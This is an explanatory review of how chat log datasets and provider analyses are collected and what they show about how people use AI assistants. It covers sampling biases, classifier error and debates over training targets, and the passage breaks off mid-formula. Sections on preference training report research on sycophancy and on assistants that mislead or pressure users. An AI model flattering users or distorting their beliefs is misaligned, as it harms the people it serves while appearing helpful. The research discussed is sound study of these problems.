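# What chat logs show about how people instruct and treat AI assistants

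## What chat log datasets are and how they are collected

A chat log is the written record of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. These assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to respond to users. Released logs are collections of real conversations that outside researchers can download, and researchers have published several since 2023. AI companies keep a far larger number of conversations private, but they have begun to publish aggregate statistics that they compute from them, called provider analyses. Much of what outsiders know about how people talk to AI assistants in daily life comes from these two sources.

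A conversation is a sequence of turns, and a turn is one message by either the user or the assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) lists the metadata stored with each conversation in WildChat, a collection of several million conversations: the model's name, the time, the number of turns, the automatically detected language, the user's country and state, and the results of automatic checks for offensive content and personal details. Each record also includes a hashed version of the user's internet address, which is a code that is always the same for the same address but does not reveal it. Researchers can use this code to guess which conversations came from one person without learning who that person is.

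A classifier, a program (now often a language model) that assigns each text to a category, checks for offensive content. Its moderation flag marks a text as containing sexual, violent, hateful or similar material, whoever it is aimed at, so a gory short story and a threat against the assistant can carry the same flag.

Chat logs were hard to get outside the companies that run chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which released a million conversations, gives three reasons. Running a public chatbot costs more than most universities can pay. The firms that run one treat their users' questions as a commercial asset. And users had little reason to spend time with the free models that researchers could host, because the commercial ones were better. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also mentions competition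 but puts privacy first, because people tell an assistant sensitive things about themselves and their employers. It adds that staff could not read millions of messages a day, and that some would be distressing to read.

### Logs that anyone can download

Researchers can get around the shortage by offering people a free chatbot and keeping the transcripts. In April 2023 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host and try out AI programs. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let Ai2 collect their chats. The first release of the resulting dataset, WildChat, holds over a million conversations from April 9, 2023 to April 30, 2024. Ai2 warns that the site drew mostly developers and that anonymity may have led people to write more freely.

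Ai2 later extended the collection to July 31, 2025 under the name WildChat-4.8M. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the open version contains only 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. Counts of insults or sexual requests in the open version therefore include only those the filter missed. Many of the remaining conversations are also repeats. In the same paper, removing exact duplicates left 2.87 million conversations, and filtering the new English ones for repeated seven-word strings removed three quarters of them. Scripts probably produced much of this repetition. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found many prompts built on identical templates, for jobs such as translation, and limited their main analysis to conversations before September 2024 to avoid most of them.

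Researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley collected the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from April to August 2023 through a website they ran for testing and comparing models. Visitors could chat with a single model, put the same question to two models of their choice, or put it to two anonymous models picked at random. The site was free and required no registration, and the researchers kept people coming back by publishing a ranking of the models. Every visitor had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to release the conversations.

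The collection covers 25 models and 210,479 internet addresses, but the conversations are spread very unevenly across the models. One version of Vicuna, a small open model that the site offered by default, accounts for about half of them, compared with 7,304 conversations with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. The collection is therefore largely a record of how people treated weak models in the middle of 2023. Zheng and colleagues kept the unsafe conversations so that others could study them, while Ai2 left them out of the open version of its collection. The older collection is therefore better for some questions about hostility and misuse.

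Both projects had to persuade people to come to a special site. The alternative is to gather conversations that users of ordinary products have already made public. An early example was ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. One version of the resulting dataset holds 94,145 conversations, and it was used to train Vicuna. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, which all let users create public links to conversations. These links follow a fixed pattern, so Yan and colleagues searched for matching addresses in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. They opened each page with an automated browser, saved the text, and used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details.

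ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 come from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude, so the dataset is weak evidence about Claude's users. It keeps features that a plain research interface lacked, such as source citations and the visible "thinking" of some models. Yan and colleagues also argue that people who know researchers are watching may behave better than usual, whereas ShareChat's users decided to share their conversations only afterwards. However, those users also chose which conversations to share.

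### Statistics from inside the companies

Providers analyze their users' conversations directly, without a special site or public links, and the text never leaves the company. Anthropic's system, Clio, is the best documented. A language model first extracts a few "facets" from each conversation, such as the topic or the user's task, while ordinary code handles simple ones, like the number of turns. The model summarizes the task briefly, under instructions to leave out private details. For example, if someone pastes in a failing program and asks what is wrong with it, the summary might be "fix an error in a Python script".

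Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the summaries by these numbers. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. For each remaining group, a model uses some examples to write a title and a description without private details, and a further check deletes any group whose description still contains private details. Clio then arranges the thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings, so an analyst can start from a heading such as "writing assistance" and move to the narrower groups under it. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

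Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private information. The first result is stronger evidence about broad topics than about tone, and Tamkin and colleagues note that the summarising model can misread sarcasm and slang. The minimum group size also hides anything rare, however serious. Anthropic's safety staff, who use Clio to find abuse, work without that minimum and can trace results to individual accounts, but outsiders cannot see those results.

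*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what data outside researchers can get. A Stanford University team wrote the questions and category definitions, and Anthropic ran them on 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The team received data on 891 groups, each with its size, a description, the distribution of every other facet within it, and tables crossing one facet with another. It did not see any of the conversations in the sample.

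To check its definitions, the team applied each one by hand to ten conversations from WildChat and compared the results with a Claude model's. Agreement was 56% at first, and the team reworded the instructions until agreement reached 100% on the sampled conversations. Because the team used those same conversations to reword the instructions, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the instructions work on the other quarter of a million. Anthropic had also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, before it shared any figures. Their removal would matter a great deal in a study of misuse, though it hardly matters in one of office work.

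*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main analysis, began with fixed lists of categories and had models assign messages to them, whereas Clio can let the groups emerge from the data. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, software removed personal details before any classification, and no member of the research team saw what users had written. The classifier labels one message at a time but also receives the ten before it, since a message like "make it shorter" is hard to interpret alone. There are 24 topics, and a separate label for whether the user is asking for information, wants something done, or is expressing a thought or feeling.

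Fixed categories cannot reveal a use that nobody anticipated, but they make trends easy to follow. For example, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives figures for messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Fixed categories also let other people make comparisons. Ma and colleagues sorted the Australian part of WildChat into OpenAI's categories and compared the results with OpenAI's figures.

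A company can also link conversations to data that no released log contains. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI surveyed users inside ChatGPT and linked heavy users' answers to automatic labels on their conversations.

The main records compare as follows.

| Record | Period | Size | User identifier | How collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to April 2024 | Over 1 million conversations | Hashed internet address | Free chatbot in exchange for the data |
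| WildChat-4.8M, open version | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3.20 million conversations | Hashed internet address | Free chatbot in exchange for the data |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations | None in the records | Site for comparing models |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | None for most products | Links that users made public |
| Clio data in Shao and colleagues | April 25 to May 9, 2026 | 249,834 conversations | Account, visible only to Anthropic | Provider analysis |
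| ChatGPT data in Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to mid-2025 | About 1.6 million messages | Account, visible only to OpenAI | Provider analysis |

### Turns, conversations and users

Percentages from these records can differ severalfold depending on whether they are percentages of messages, conversations or users. For example, twenty people might hold 100 conversations with an assistant in a month, with five user messages in each, or 500 in total. One is a power user who holds 62 of the conversations, while the other nineteen people hold two each. The power user insults the assistant once in each of 19 conversations, and one other person insults it once. Insults then make up 4% of user messages (20 of 500) and occur in 20% of conversations (20 of 100), and 10% of users have written one (2 of 20). All three figures are correct, and a careless writer could report any of them as "how often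 people insult AI".

Zheng and colleagues called a conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M unsafe if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any message in it, which gave 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. For the same collection, Yan and colleagues quote rates of 3.08% for user messages and 4.12% for the assistant's replies, though the version of the tool may have differed. Long conversations raise the per-conversation rate because each extra message is another chance of a flag.

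Even the people who produce chat log data mix up conversations and messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the announcement of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, gives 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. The word "turn" is also ambiguous. In Yan and colleagues' table comparing datasets, a collection of single questions with single answers has one turn per conversation, so a "turn" there must be a message and its reply. ShareChat's average of 4.62 turns per conversation is therefore about nine messages.

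Users are the hardest unit to count. Companies can count accounts, but researchers using WildChat have to rely on hashed IP addresses, and a whole office can share one address while a single person can use several in a day. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of about 1.8 million addresses, but about a fifth of all conversations. The published records for LMSYS-Chat-1M and most of ShareChat do not identify users even this roughly, so nobody can tell whether a hundred rude conversations came from a hundred people or from one.

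### Precision and recall

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so nearly every percentage also depends on a classifier, which flags some items wrongly and misses some true cases. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

Suppose a classifier searches the 500 messages above, 20 of which are insults. It flags 16 messages, of which 12 are insults and four are friendly teasing. Its precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Someone who only counts flags will report insults in 3.2% of messages, when the true figure is 4%. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall corrects this: 3.2% × 0.75 / 0.60 = 4%. Accuracy is little help here because the classifier labels 97.6% of the messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything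 would still get 96% right.

The correction works only where the two measures come from the same sort of data, because precision falls sharply when the thing sought is rare. If the same classifier is run on 10,000 messages that also contain just 20 insults, it still finds 12 of them. But at the same rate of false alarms (4 in 480), it also flags about 83 harmless messages, so its precision drops from 75% to about 13%. Insults, threats and declarations of love are all rare in most logs, so a classifier that did well on a test set with many examples of them may be mostly wrong when it flags messages in real logs.

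Published classifiers have errors of this size. *WildFeedback* (2024) compared human judgements with those of a GPT model used to detect signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages. For satisfaction, precision and recall were both about 73%, so false positives and missed cases roughly cancel out in a total. For dissatisfaction, precision was 83% but recall was only 48%. The model would therefore flag about 58% as many dissatisfied messages as the human annotators did, making users look more content than they were. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another about dissatisfaction, hardly more than the model agreed with them, so the human labels are themselves uncertain.

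## Three views of what the logs can tell developers

Developers use records of real conversations to choose what to test a model on and what to train it to do. Some researchers think released logs are better for these purposes, while others favor providers' analyses. A third group doubts that any record of what users do can settle how an assistant ought to treat them. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the works below contain arguments for more than one.

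### The case for released logs

*WildChat*, the paper in which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) introduced the collection of that name, starts from how developers build a chatbot. They first train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and often train it further on people's preferences between its answers. Text for the first step is easy to get, but companies usually keep their example conversations private, so outside researchers have often had to use conversations that experts wrote for the purpose, many of them a single question and answer. Conversations with real users are messier, because people fail to say what they want, mix languages and change the subject. One WildChat user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed and, in the next message, asked for the code of a homepage.

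Zhao and colleagues describe WildChat as "a closer approximation than existing datasets" to real use. To support this, they fine-tuned copies of one small model, each on the opening prompts of a different collection, and measured how well each copy could predict the prompts in the others. If training on one collection makes another's prompts easy to predict, the first probably contains most of what the second does. On two of the other collections, the copy trained on WildChat did better than every copy except the one trained on that collection. This is good evidence that WildChat is varied, but weak evidence about its proportions, since a collection can contain every kind of request and still have far too many of one kind.

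Zhao and colleagues also set aside 14,743 conversations for WildBench, which tests new models on difficult requests from real users. They raise the objection that a small set of carefully chosen examples may be enough to train a good assistant, and reply that real conversations are also valuable for studying users.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of the stories people request in WildChat, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) argue that tests written without such logs can go wrong in two ways. First, the prompts are too simple. Researchers, including Gupta and colleagues, have tested models with one-line requests for, say, a poem about family in the style of a sonnet, while a WildChat user may supply names, backstories and a plot, and then revise the request for days. Second, the standard of quality may be wrong, because researchers often mark stories down for being predictable, while many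 readers of romance or erotica want predictable stories.

Gupta and colleagues also write of OpenAI and Anthropic that "we have reason to doubt what they disclose". For example, recent reports from both companies don't mention erotic content, although journalists and earlier studies of WildChat have found plenty of it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have counted it under a broad heading such as content creation. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of story writing in WildChat, argues that without public data, knowledge of how people use chatbots would be "locked inside for-profit companies".

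This suspicion is only partly fair. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, describes users who treat Claude as a romantic partner or address it as "Master", which is unflattering to the company. But outsiders cannot make a company study a subject it would rather avoid, and when it does study one, they cannot reread the conversations to check its findings.

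Supporters of released logs mostly make modest claims about whose chats they contain. Besides the bias towards developers, Zhao and colleagues warn of a possible bias towards users of the Reddit forums where people had shared the link. Gupta and colleagues call WildChat "likely the best public dataset that exists" but say it is not a representative sample. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) calls WildChat a "cornerstone" and uses it rather than LMSYS-Chat-1M because WildChat's richer metadata let researchers follow behaviour over time.

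Some descriptions are less careful. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) praises WildChat's "unfiltered, unsolicited conversations" across the full range of use, yet excludes those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable from its analysis. The exclusion may be sensible for a study of failed tasks, but it means two findings "from WildChat" can describe quite different sets of conversations.

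### The case for provider analyses

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with records of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft assistant, and write that WildChat "does not represent typical user–AI interactions". Researchers can sample a provider's data in ways that they can't sample WildChat. Microsoft can recognize Copilot's users by their logins and cookies, so researchers can draw people at random from everyone who used the product. Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, because a simple random draw would have produced very few heavy users. To represent the service as a whole, they separately took about 1,000 random conversations from each day. WildChat's users selected themselves by finding the site, and reweighting the data can't make up for the kinds of people who never used it.

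Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. This matters because other researchers have used WildChat to fine-tune models and build tests. If its users are unusually skilled with AI, a model that does well on their requests may still serve beginners badly. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore urge particular care when a developer wants to imitate the average user.

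Provider data can also help developers tell whether a trend comes from existing users changing their habits or from new users joining. Copilot's users as a group wrote more complex messages during 2024, but individuals barely changed, and most of the trend came from newcomers with different habits. A developer who saw only the overall trend might wrongly expect users to discover better ways of working by themselves.

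Shao and colleagues chose Anthropic's data over WildChat for a similar reason, citing WildChat's "systematic user-group skew". They describe their work as independent and take sole responsibility for its conclusions. Outsiders chose the questions, which partly addresses the complaint that companies report only what suits them, but the team could not check the answers against the conversations.

"Ordinary use" in these studies means ordinary use of one product. Around half of the tasks people brought to Copilot in 2024 were simple factual lookups, which may not hold for other assistants. The Claude sample leaves out products such as Claude Code, in which the model carries out longer programming tasks. Shao and colleagues say such products account for a large and growing share of AI use at work. A random sample of one company's customers describes those customers much better than a self-selected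 sample does, but it isn't a random sample of everyone who uses AI.

### The case against taking behaviour as a guide

A developer also has to choose a training target, the behaviour that training rewards or asks the model to imitate. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods use a poor one. People usually rate or compare individual answers, and training then rewards the model for the kind they preferred. This assumes that an answer that pleases someone now will also do them good in the long run. But a log can record a satisfied user even when the answer didn't help them. A student who receives a finished essay may be pleased and learn nothing, and someone who has quarrelled with a friend may enjoy being told they were right and become less willing to make up.

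The second example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for well-being, traces it to preference labels from single sessions. These labels are easy to collect, but they favour answers that feel supportive at the time, often because the model accepts the user's version of events. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adds that an AI that seeks a relationship with the user is most appealing in single interactions, which is when developers collect preferences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested a way of asking people about a model's answers again later, and some revised their earlier judgements.

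Longer logs would not necessarily solve the problem. Denton and colleagues point to the systems that recommend videos and posts. Platforms first optimized these systems for clicks. When clicks proved a poor guide, they switched to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. But people come back both to things that are good for them and to things they can't stop using, so even a chat log covering years would be ambiguous in the same way.

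Sharma and colleagues focus on autonomy. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their real position. The person could be pleased with the assistant in all three cases.

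Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a marked potential for this kind of harm. They see a possible conflict between short-term preferences and long-term interests, but they also say that many people may simply want to defer to someone. They do not consider deference harmful in itself. They also do not want developers to supply the right values, which they believe "each person must discover for themselves".

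Denton and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it is paternalistic for a developer to decide that an answer users like is bad for them. They note that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and they don't want to replace users' preferences with one fixed idea of welfare or give up short-term usefulness. They also admit that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and that a change in someone's life is difficult to trace to a model's behaviour. For now, their case against relying on immediate approval is stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

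Consent raises a separate objection, which would hold even if approval were a perfect guide to benefit. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The law largely leaves it to users to read such policies, and few do. Yet *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presented 300 American ChatGPT users with imaginary cases of data sharing, found that consent affected how acceptable they considered the sharing, while the recipient and purpose had no detectable effect.

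### How far the views combine

Some people in Sharma and colleagues' data ask an assistant whether their partner is manipulative. A developer deciding how the assistant should respond can read the exact words of such requests in released logs, along with the replies and what users wrote next, and anyone who disputes a label can read the conversation. A provider can estimate how common the requests are among its customers. Someone would have to ask users weeks later or run an experiment to learn whether a confident verdict helped them. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that span several conversations, and randomized trials.

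Researchers already combine the two kinds of record. Hicke and Tomlinson analyzed WildChat alongside Copilot partly because they could publish their code and labels for WildChat, while Microsoft's conversations had to stay private. Shao and colleagues used WildChat to develop the labels that Anthropic later applied to Claude conversations. On 10,000 WildChat conversations, they checked whether each set of labels separated the conversations or put nearly all of them in one category. They gave each set a score, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. The score is the entropy, the sum of −p log p over the K categories, divided by log K, where p is the share of conversations in each category. The labels for how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. A high score does not mean that the labels are correct, since labels assigned at random would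 score close to 1.

The objection about approval also largely doesn't apply when a developer takes realistic requests from logs and gets the standard for a good answer from somewhere else. Tests built this way keep most of what Gupta and colleagues want. Fine-tuning on raw conversations, as Zhao and colleagues did, is harder to reconcile with this approach, because the model learns to imitate the recorded replies whether or not they helped anyone.

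### Where the views part

Both camps accept that WildChat's users are unusual but disagree about how much this matters. Heavy users' chats are useful for testing whether a model can handle strange or elaborate requests, but they distort any estimate of how common such requests are. How much this matters depends largely on whether heavy users do the same things as everyone else, only more often, or do different things. Gupta and colleagues think ChatGPT and Claude users probably have the same habits, but say they can't be certain.

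A second dispute is over what the labels measure. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model judge whether each conversation completed the user's task. When two people judged a sample, their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model also marked many WildChat conversations as incomplete because the user had no task and only wrote something like "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the label as a sign of how concrete the task was. Outsiders can find such problems in released logs, but they depend on the company to look for them in private ones.

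Whether users' approval reflects how much they benefit probably varies by subject. Someone who asks for a working program can often find out the same day whether it works, but the effects of advice about a marriage may take years to appear. The thumbs-up data cannot show how closely approval and benefit match, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Follow-up studies could test this by comparing users' immediate judgements with later ones. If the two mostly matched, the critics' case would be much weaker. If they differed mainly in certain areas, developers could give approval less weight there.

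The last issue is what users consent to. WildChat's users accepted an agreement that allowed research, service improvement and product development, then clicked "OK" on a second notice about publication. This consent is far more explicit than a default in a privacy policy, though Gupta and colleagues wonder how many users read or understood the agreement. WildChat's consent also permits more, since strangers can download the conversations. Neither arrangement requires consent from the other people users write about, such as the partner in the example above.

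## Whether released logs represent ordinary users

Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Bing Copilot is the best evidence on how unusual WildChat's users are. Their main sample contains 11,905 Copilot users, who held 812,650 conversations in the English-language version between April and September 2024. The records don't mark anyone's first conversation, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months and treated the rest as new users. They then grouped the users by how many days they used Copilot: 1 to 10 (low activity), 11 to 25 (middle), or 26 or more (high).

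GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each conversation to one of 30 subjects, such as travel or programming, and to one of nine intents, such as looking up a fact or generating text. It labelled WildChat the same way. The table gives the share of conversations on some of these subjects.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
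|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Home and auto | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Among low-activity users, creative writing is about six times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, and programming is almost three times as common. Household repairs and holidays are much rarer in WildChat. Other subjects, including small talk, gaming, and law and politics, are about equally common in both.

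To compare whole distributions, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of two distributions departs from an even mixture of them and is 0 if they are identical. WildChat scored 0.34 against low-activity Copilot users for intents and 0.28 for subjects. Against high-activity users it scored 0.26 and 0.19, so it is closer to them. (The published shares for low-activity users give a divergence of about 0.08 for subjects. The square root of that is 0.29, so the paper's figures are probably square roots, on a scale that ends at about 0.83.)

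Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat contains too many power users, probably because it was hosted on Hugging Face. That explains only part of the gap in creative writing between WildChat and Copilot. Even Copilot's high-activity users devoted 6.4% of their conversations to creative writing, less than half the share in either WildChat group. Creative writing also becomes more common with activity in Copilot but less common in WildChat. Something besides heavy use drew people to WildChat to write stories. Free access to GPT-4 without an account is one plausible reason.

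### Heavy users who visited once

Hicke and Tomlinson inferred from people's requests that WildChat's users were heavy users, since nobody knows how much they used other assistants. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 2.64 million users in the full collection, identified by their addresses, and nearly 95% of them had a single conversation. But someone who tried WildChat once may have used ChatGPT every day elsewhere, and a person whose address changes appears in the count as several one-time users.

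Karnam and colleagues instead recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where people do surveys and small tasks for pay. The users requested their chat histories from OpenAI under the European Union's data protection law and donated them to the researchers. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 WildChat users met the same standard, and the researchers compared a random 300 of them with the donors. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations (125,495 in WildChat and 138,231 from the donors), but WildChat's averaged 2.6 exchanges and the donors' 6.0. So WildChat's regular users had much shorter conversations than regular ChatGPT users, even if they resemble heavy users of other assistants in their choice of subjects.

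The donors wrote most of their chats before they heard of the study, so being observed can hardly have changed their behaviour, though it may have changed how WildChat's users behaved. But 61% of the donors were men, 83% were under 45, and all were willing to sell their chat histories for a few dollars, so their data are better evidence of how long regular users talk than of what the general public talks about.

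Released logs differ from one another too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied English conversations in which the user replied to at least one answer. Users replied an average of 6.9 times per conversation in ShareChat and 3.3 times in WildChat. When they replied to an answer with a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. A language model applied the labels, and one person who reviewed samples of its positive cases agreed with about nine in ten. Nobody measured how many cases it missed. People may prefer to share conversations in which they caught the assistant making a mistake, but ShareChat also covers several products, which could explain the difference too.

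Hicke and Tomlinson urge caution about their results for individual WildChat users, because hashed addresses identify people only roughly. This may be one reason WildChat's activity groups look so alike. The rough identification doesn't affect the overall difference between WildChat and Copilot, but differences in filtering and timing might. Probable bots were removed from Microsoft's data, while the WildChat data still included some scripted requests. All of the Copilot data come from 2024, when people's use of it was changing quickly. Requests to generate text rose from 6.1% of Copilot conversations in the first ten days of the study to 11.6% in the last ten.

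Despite these differences, text generation grew and simple factual lookups declined in both WildChat and Copilot, and individual users changed little in either. But more complex research grew in Copilot and shrank in WildChat. Copilot's users also settled on fewer kinds of task over time, while WildChat's low- and middle-activity users tried more. A trend in WildChat is therefore worth checking for in other logs, but it won't always appear there.

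### Scripts in the later data

Much of the later part of WildChat isn't conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations in the collection shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 of these shared openings, which account for 39% of the open version of WildChat-4.8M. The ten most common account for over 15% of it.

The most common prompt, found in 200,698 conversations, gives the model the role of an AI named Zexy in a group chat for Blockman Go, an online game. Other prompts are for deciding whether a text is a job description, tidying up lists of ingredients, or writing about films in Russian. Someone wrote each of these prompts once, and software presumably sent it thousands of times with new material attached. Members of the Blockman Go group may well have typed the messages that followed the Zexy prompt, but whoever built the bot wrote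 the instructions to be playful and add emoji.

Nine of the ten most common templates surged after September 2024. The exception, with 145,547 conversations, turns short ideas into prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Removing every templated conversation cut the later traffic spikes by more than half but left implausible numbers of users, so Hicke and Tomlinson relied on the date instead. They note that their strict definition probably misses other scripts.

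These scripts may explain the rise in self-expression in Ma and colleagues' study of Australian WildChat conversations. This category, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role-play, generally made up less than 10% of conversations until late 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that users broadened what they did with ChatGPT as they grew familiar with it. But the whole rise occurred in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded, and conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns. A chat bot that sends each message as a new conversation would produce the same pattern. The mix of languages is also unusual for Australia, with 11.3% of the conversations in Persian and 3.1% in Yoruba. Some of the traffic may have come from elsewhere through Australian servers.

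### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

The largest study of ordinary use is by Chatterji and colleagues, a team of OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, they randomly sampled messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, which excludes business accounts. Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. According to OpenAI's summary, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted something done in 40%, and expressed themselves in 11%.

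United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports the study's finding that programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. It cites the last two figures as evidence against the "myth" that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 47 million a day. The figures also don't show how many users write such messages, or whether a few people write most of them.

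The 1.9% also depends on how the categories are defined. Under the classifier's instructions, which OpenAI published with later data, "Im feeling worried" belongs in relationships and personal reflection. A request to be the user's "AI girlfriend" belongs in games and role-play, a request for tips on reducing stress in health and self-care, and a story in fiction. One lonely person's messages could therefore fall into four categories, so the 1.9% is a reasonable estimate of how often people openly discuss feelings and relationships but not of how often they turn to ChatGPT for comfort.

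OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series, OpenAI Signals, based on 100,000 messages a month. Signals uses the same categories but samples differently, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. The original study chose conversations at random and then took one message from each, while Signals chooses from all messages. In Signals, a conversation with 99 user messages counts 99 times as much as one with a single message, whereas the original study weighted them equally. Long role-plays and long talks about a relationship should therefore count for more in Signals. This may help explain why expressing makes up 18.1% of messages in the Signals figures that Ma and colleagues use, compared with 11% in the original study, although the two also cover different periods.

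OpenAI also adds random noise to the published shares so that nobody can use them to work out what any particular message was about. The noise has little effect on global totals but more on the shares for small groups, such as users in one US state, because those shares are based on a small part of the 100,000 messages.

WildChat stopped collecting chats in July 2025, so it could hardly have recorded the uses described in the newest figures. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia (making, analyzing or finding images and other media) reached 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a new image model in April. In Brazil and Colombia, it was more than 10%. People were also more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it.

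### WildChat in OpenAI's categories

Ma and colleagues' comparison of WildChat with ChatGPT sets 37,845 Australian conversations against global figures from Signals.

| Category | Australian WildChat (conversations) | Signals, global (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
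| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues interpret the gaps partly as a local tendency among Australians to use ChatGPT to get tasks done. They also sampled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and the work-related share was 40.9% in Britain, 51.0% in the United States, 53.0% in Canada and 83.8% in China. All five countries are above the global Signals figure, so WildChat itself, or the change from counting messages to counting conversations, probably accounts for some of the Australian gap. OpenAI began publishing country-level figures in August 2026, which would allow a fairer comparison between Australians in WildChat and Australians on ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues call their comparison descriptive, and they did not check the borrowed classifiers against human labels for their own data.

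### Reweighting the log

A researcher who knows how a log's contents differ from ordinary use can try to correct for the difference by giving each conversation a weight:

weight = the category's share in ordinary use ÷ its share in the log

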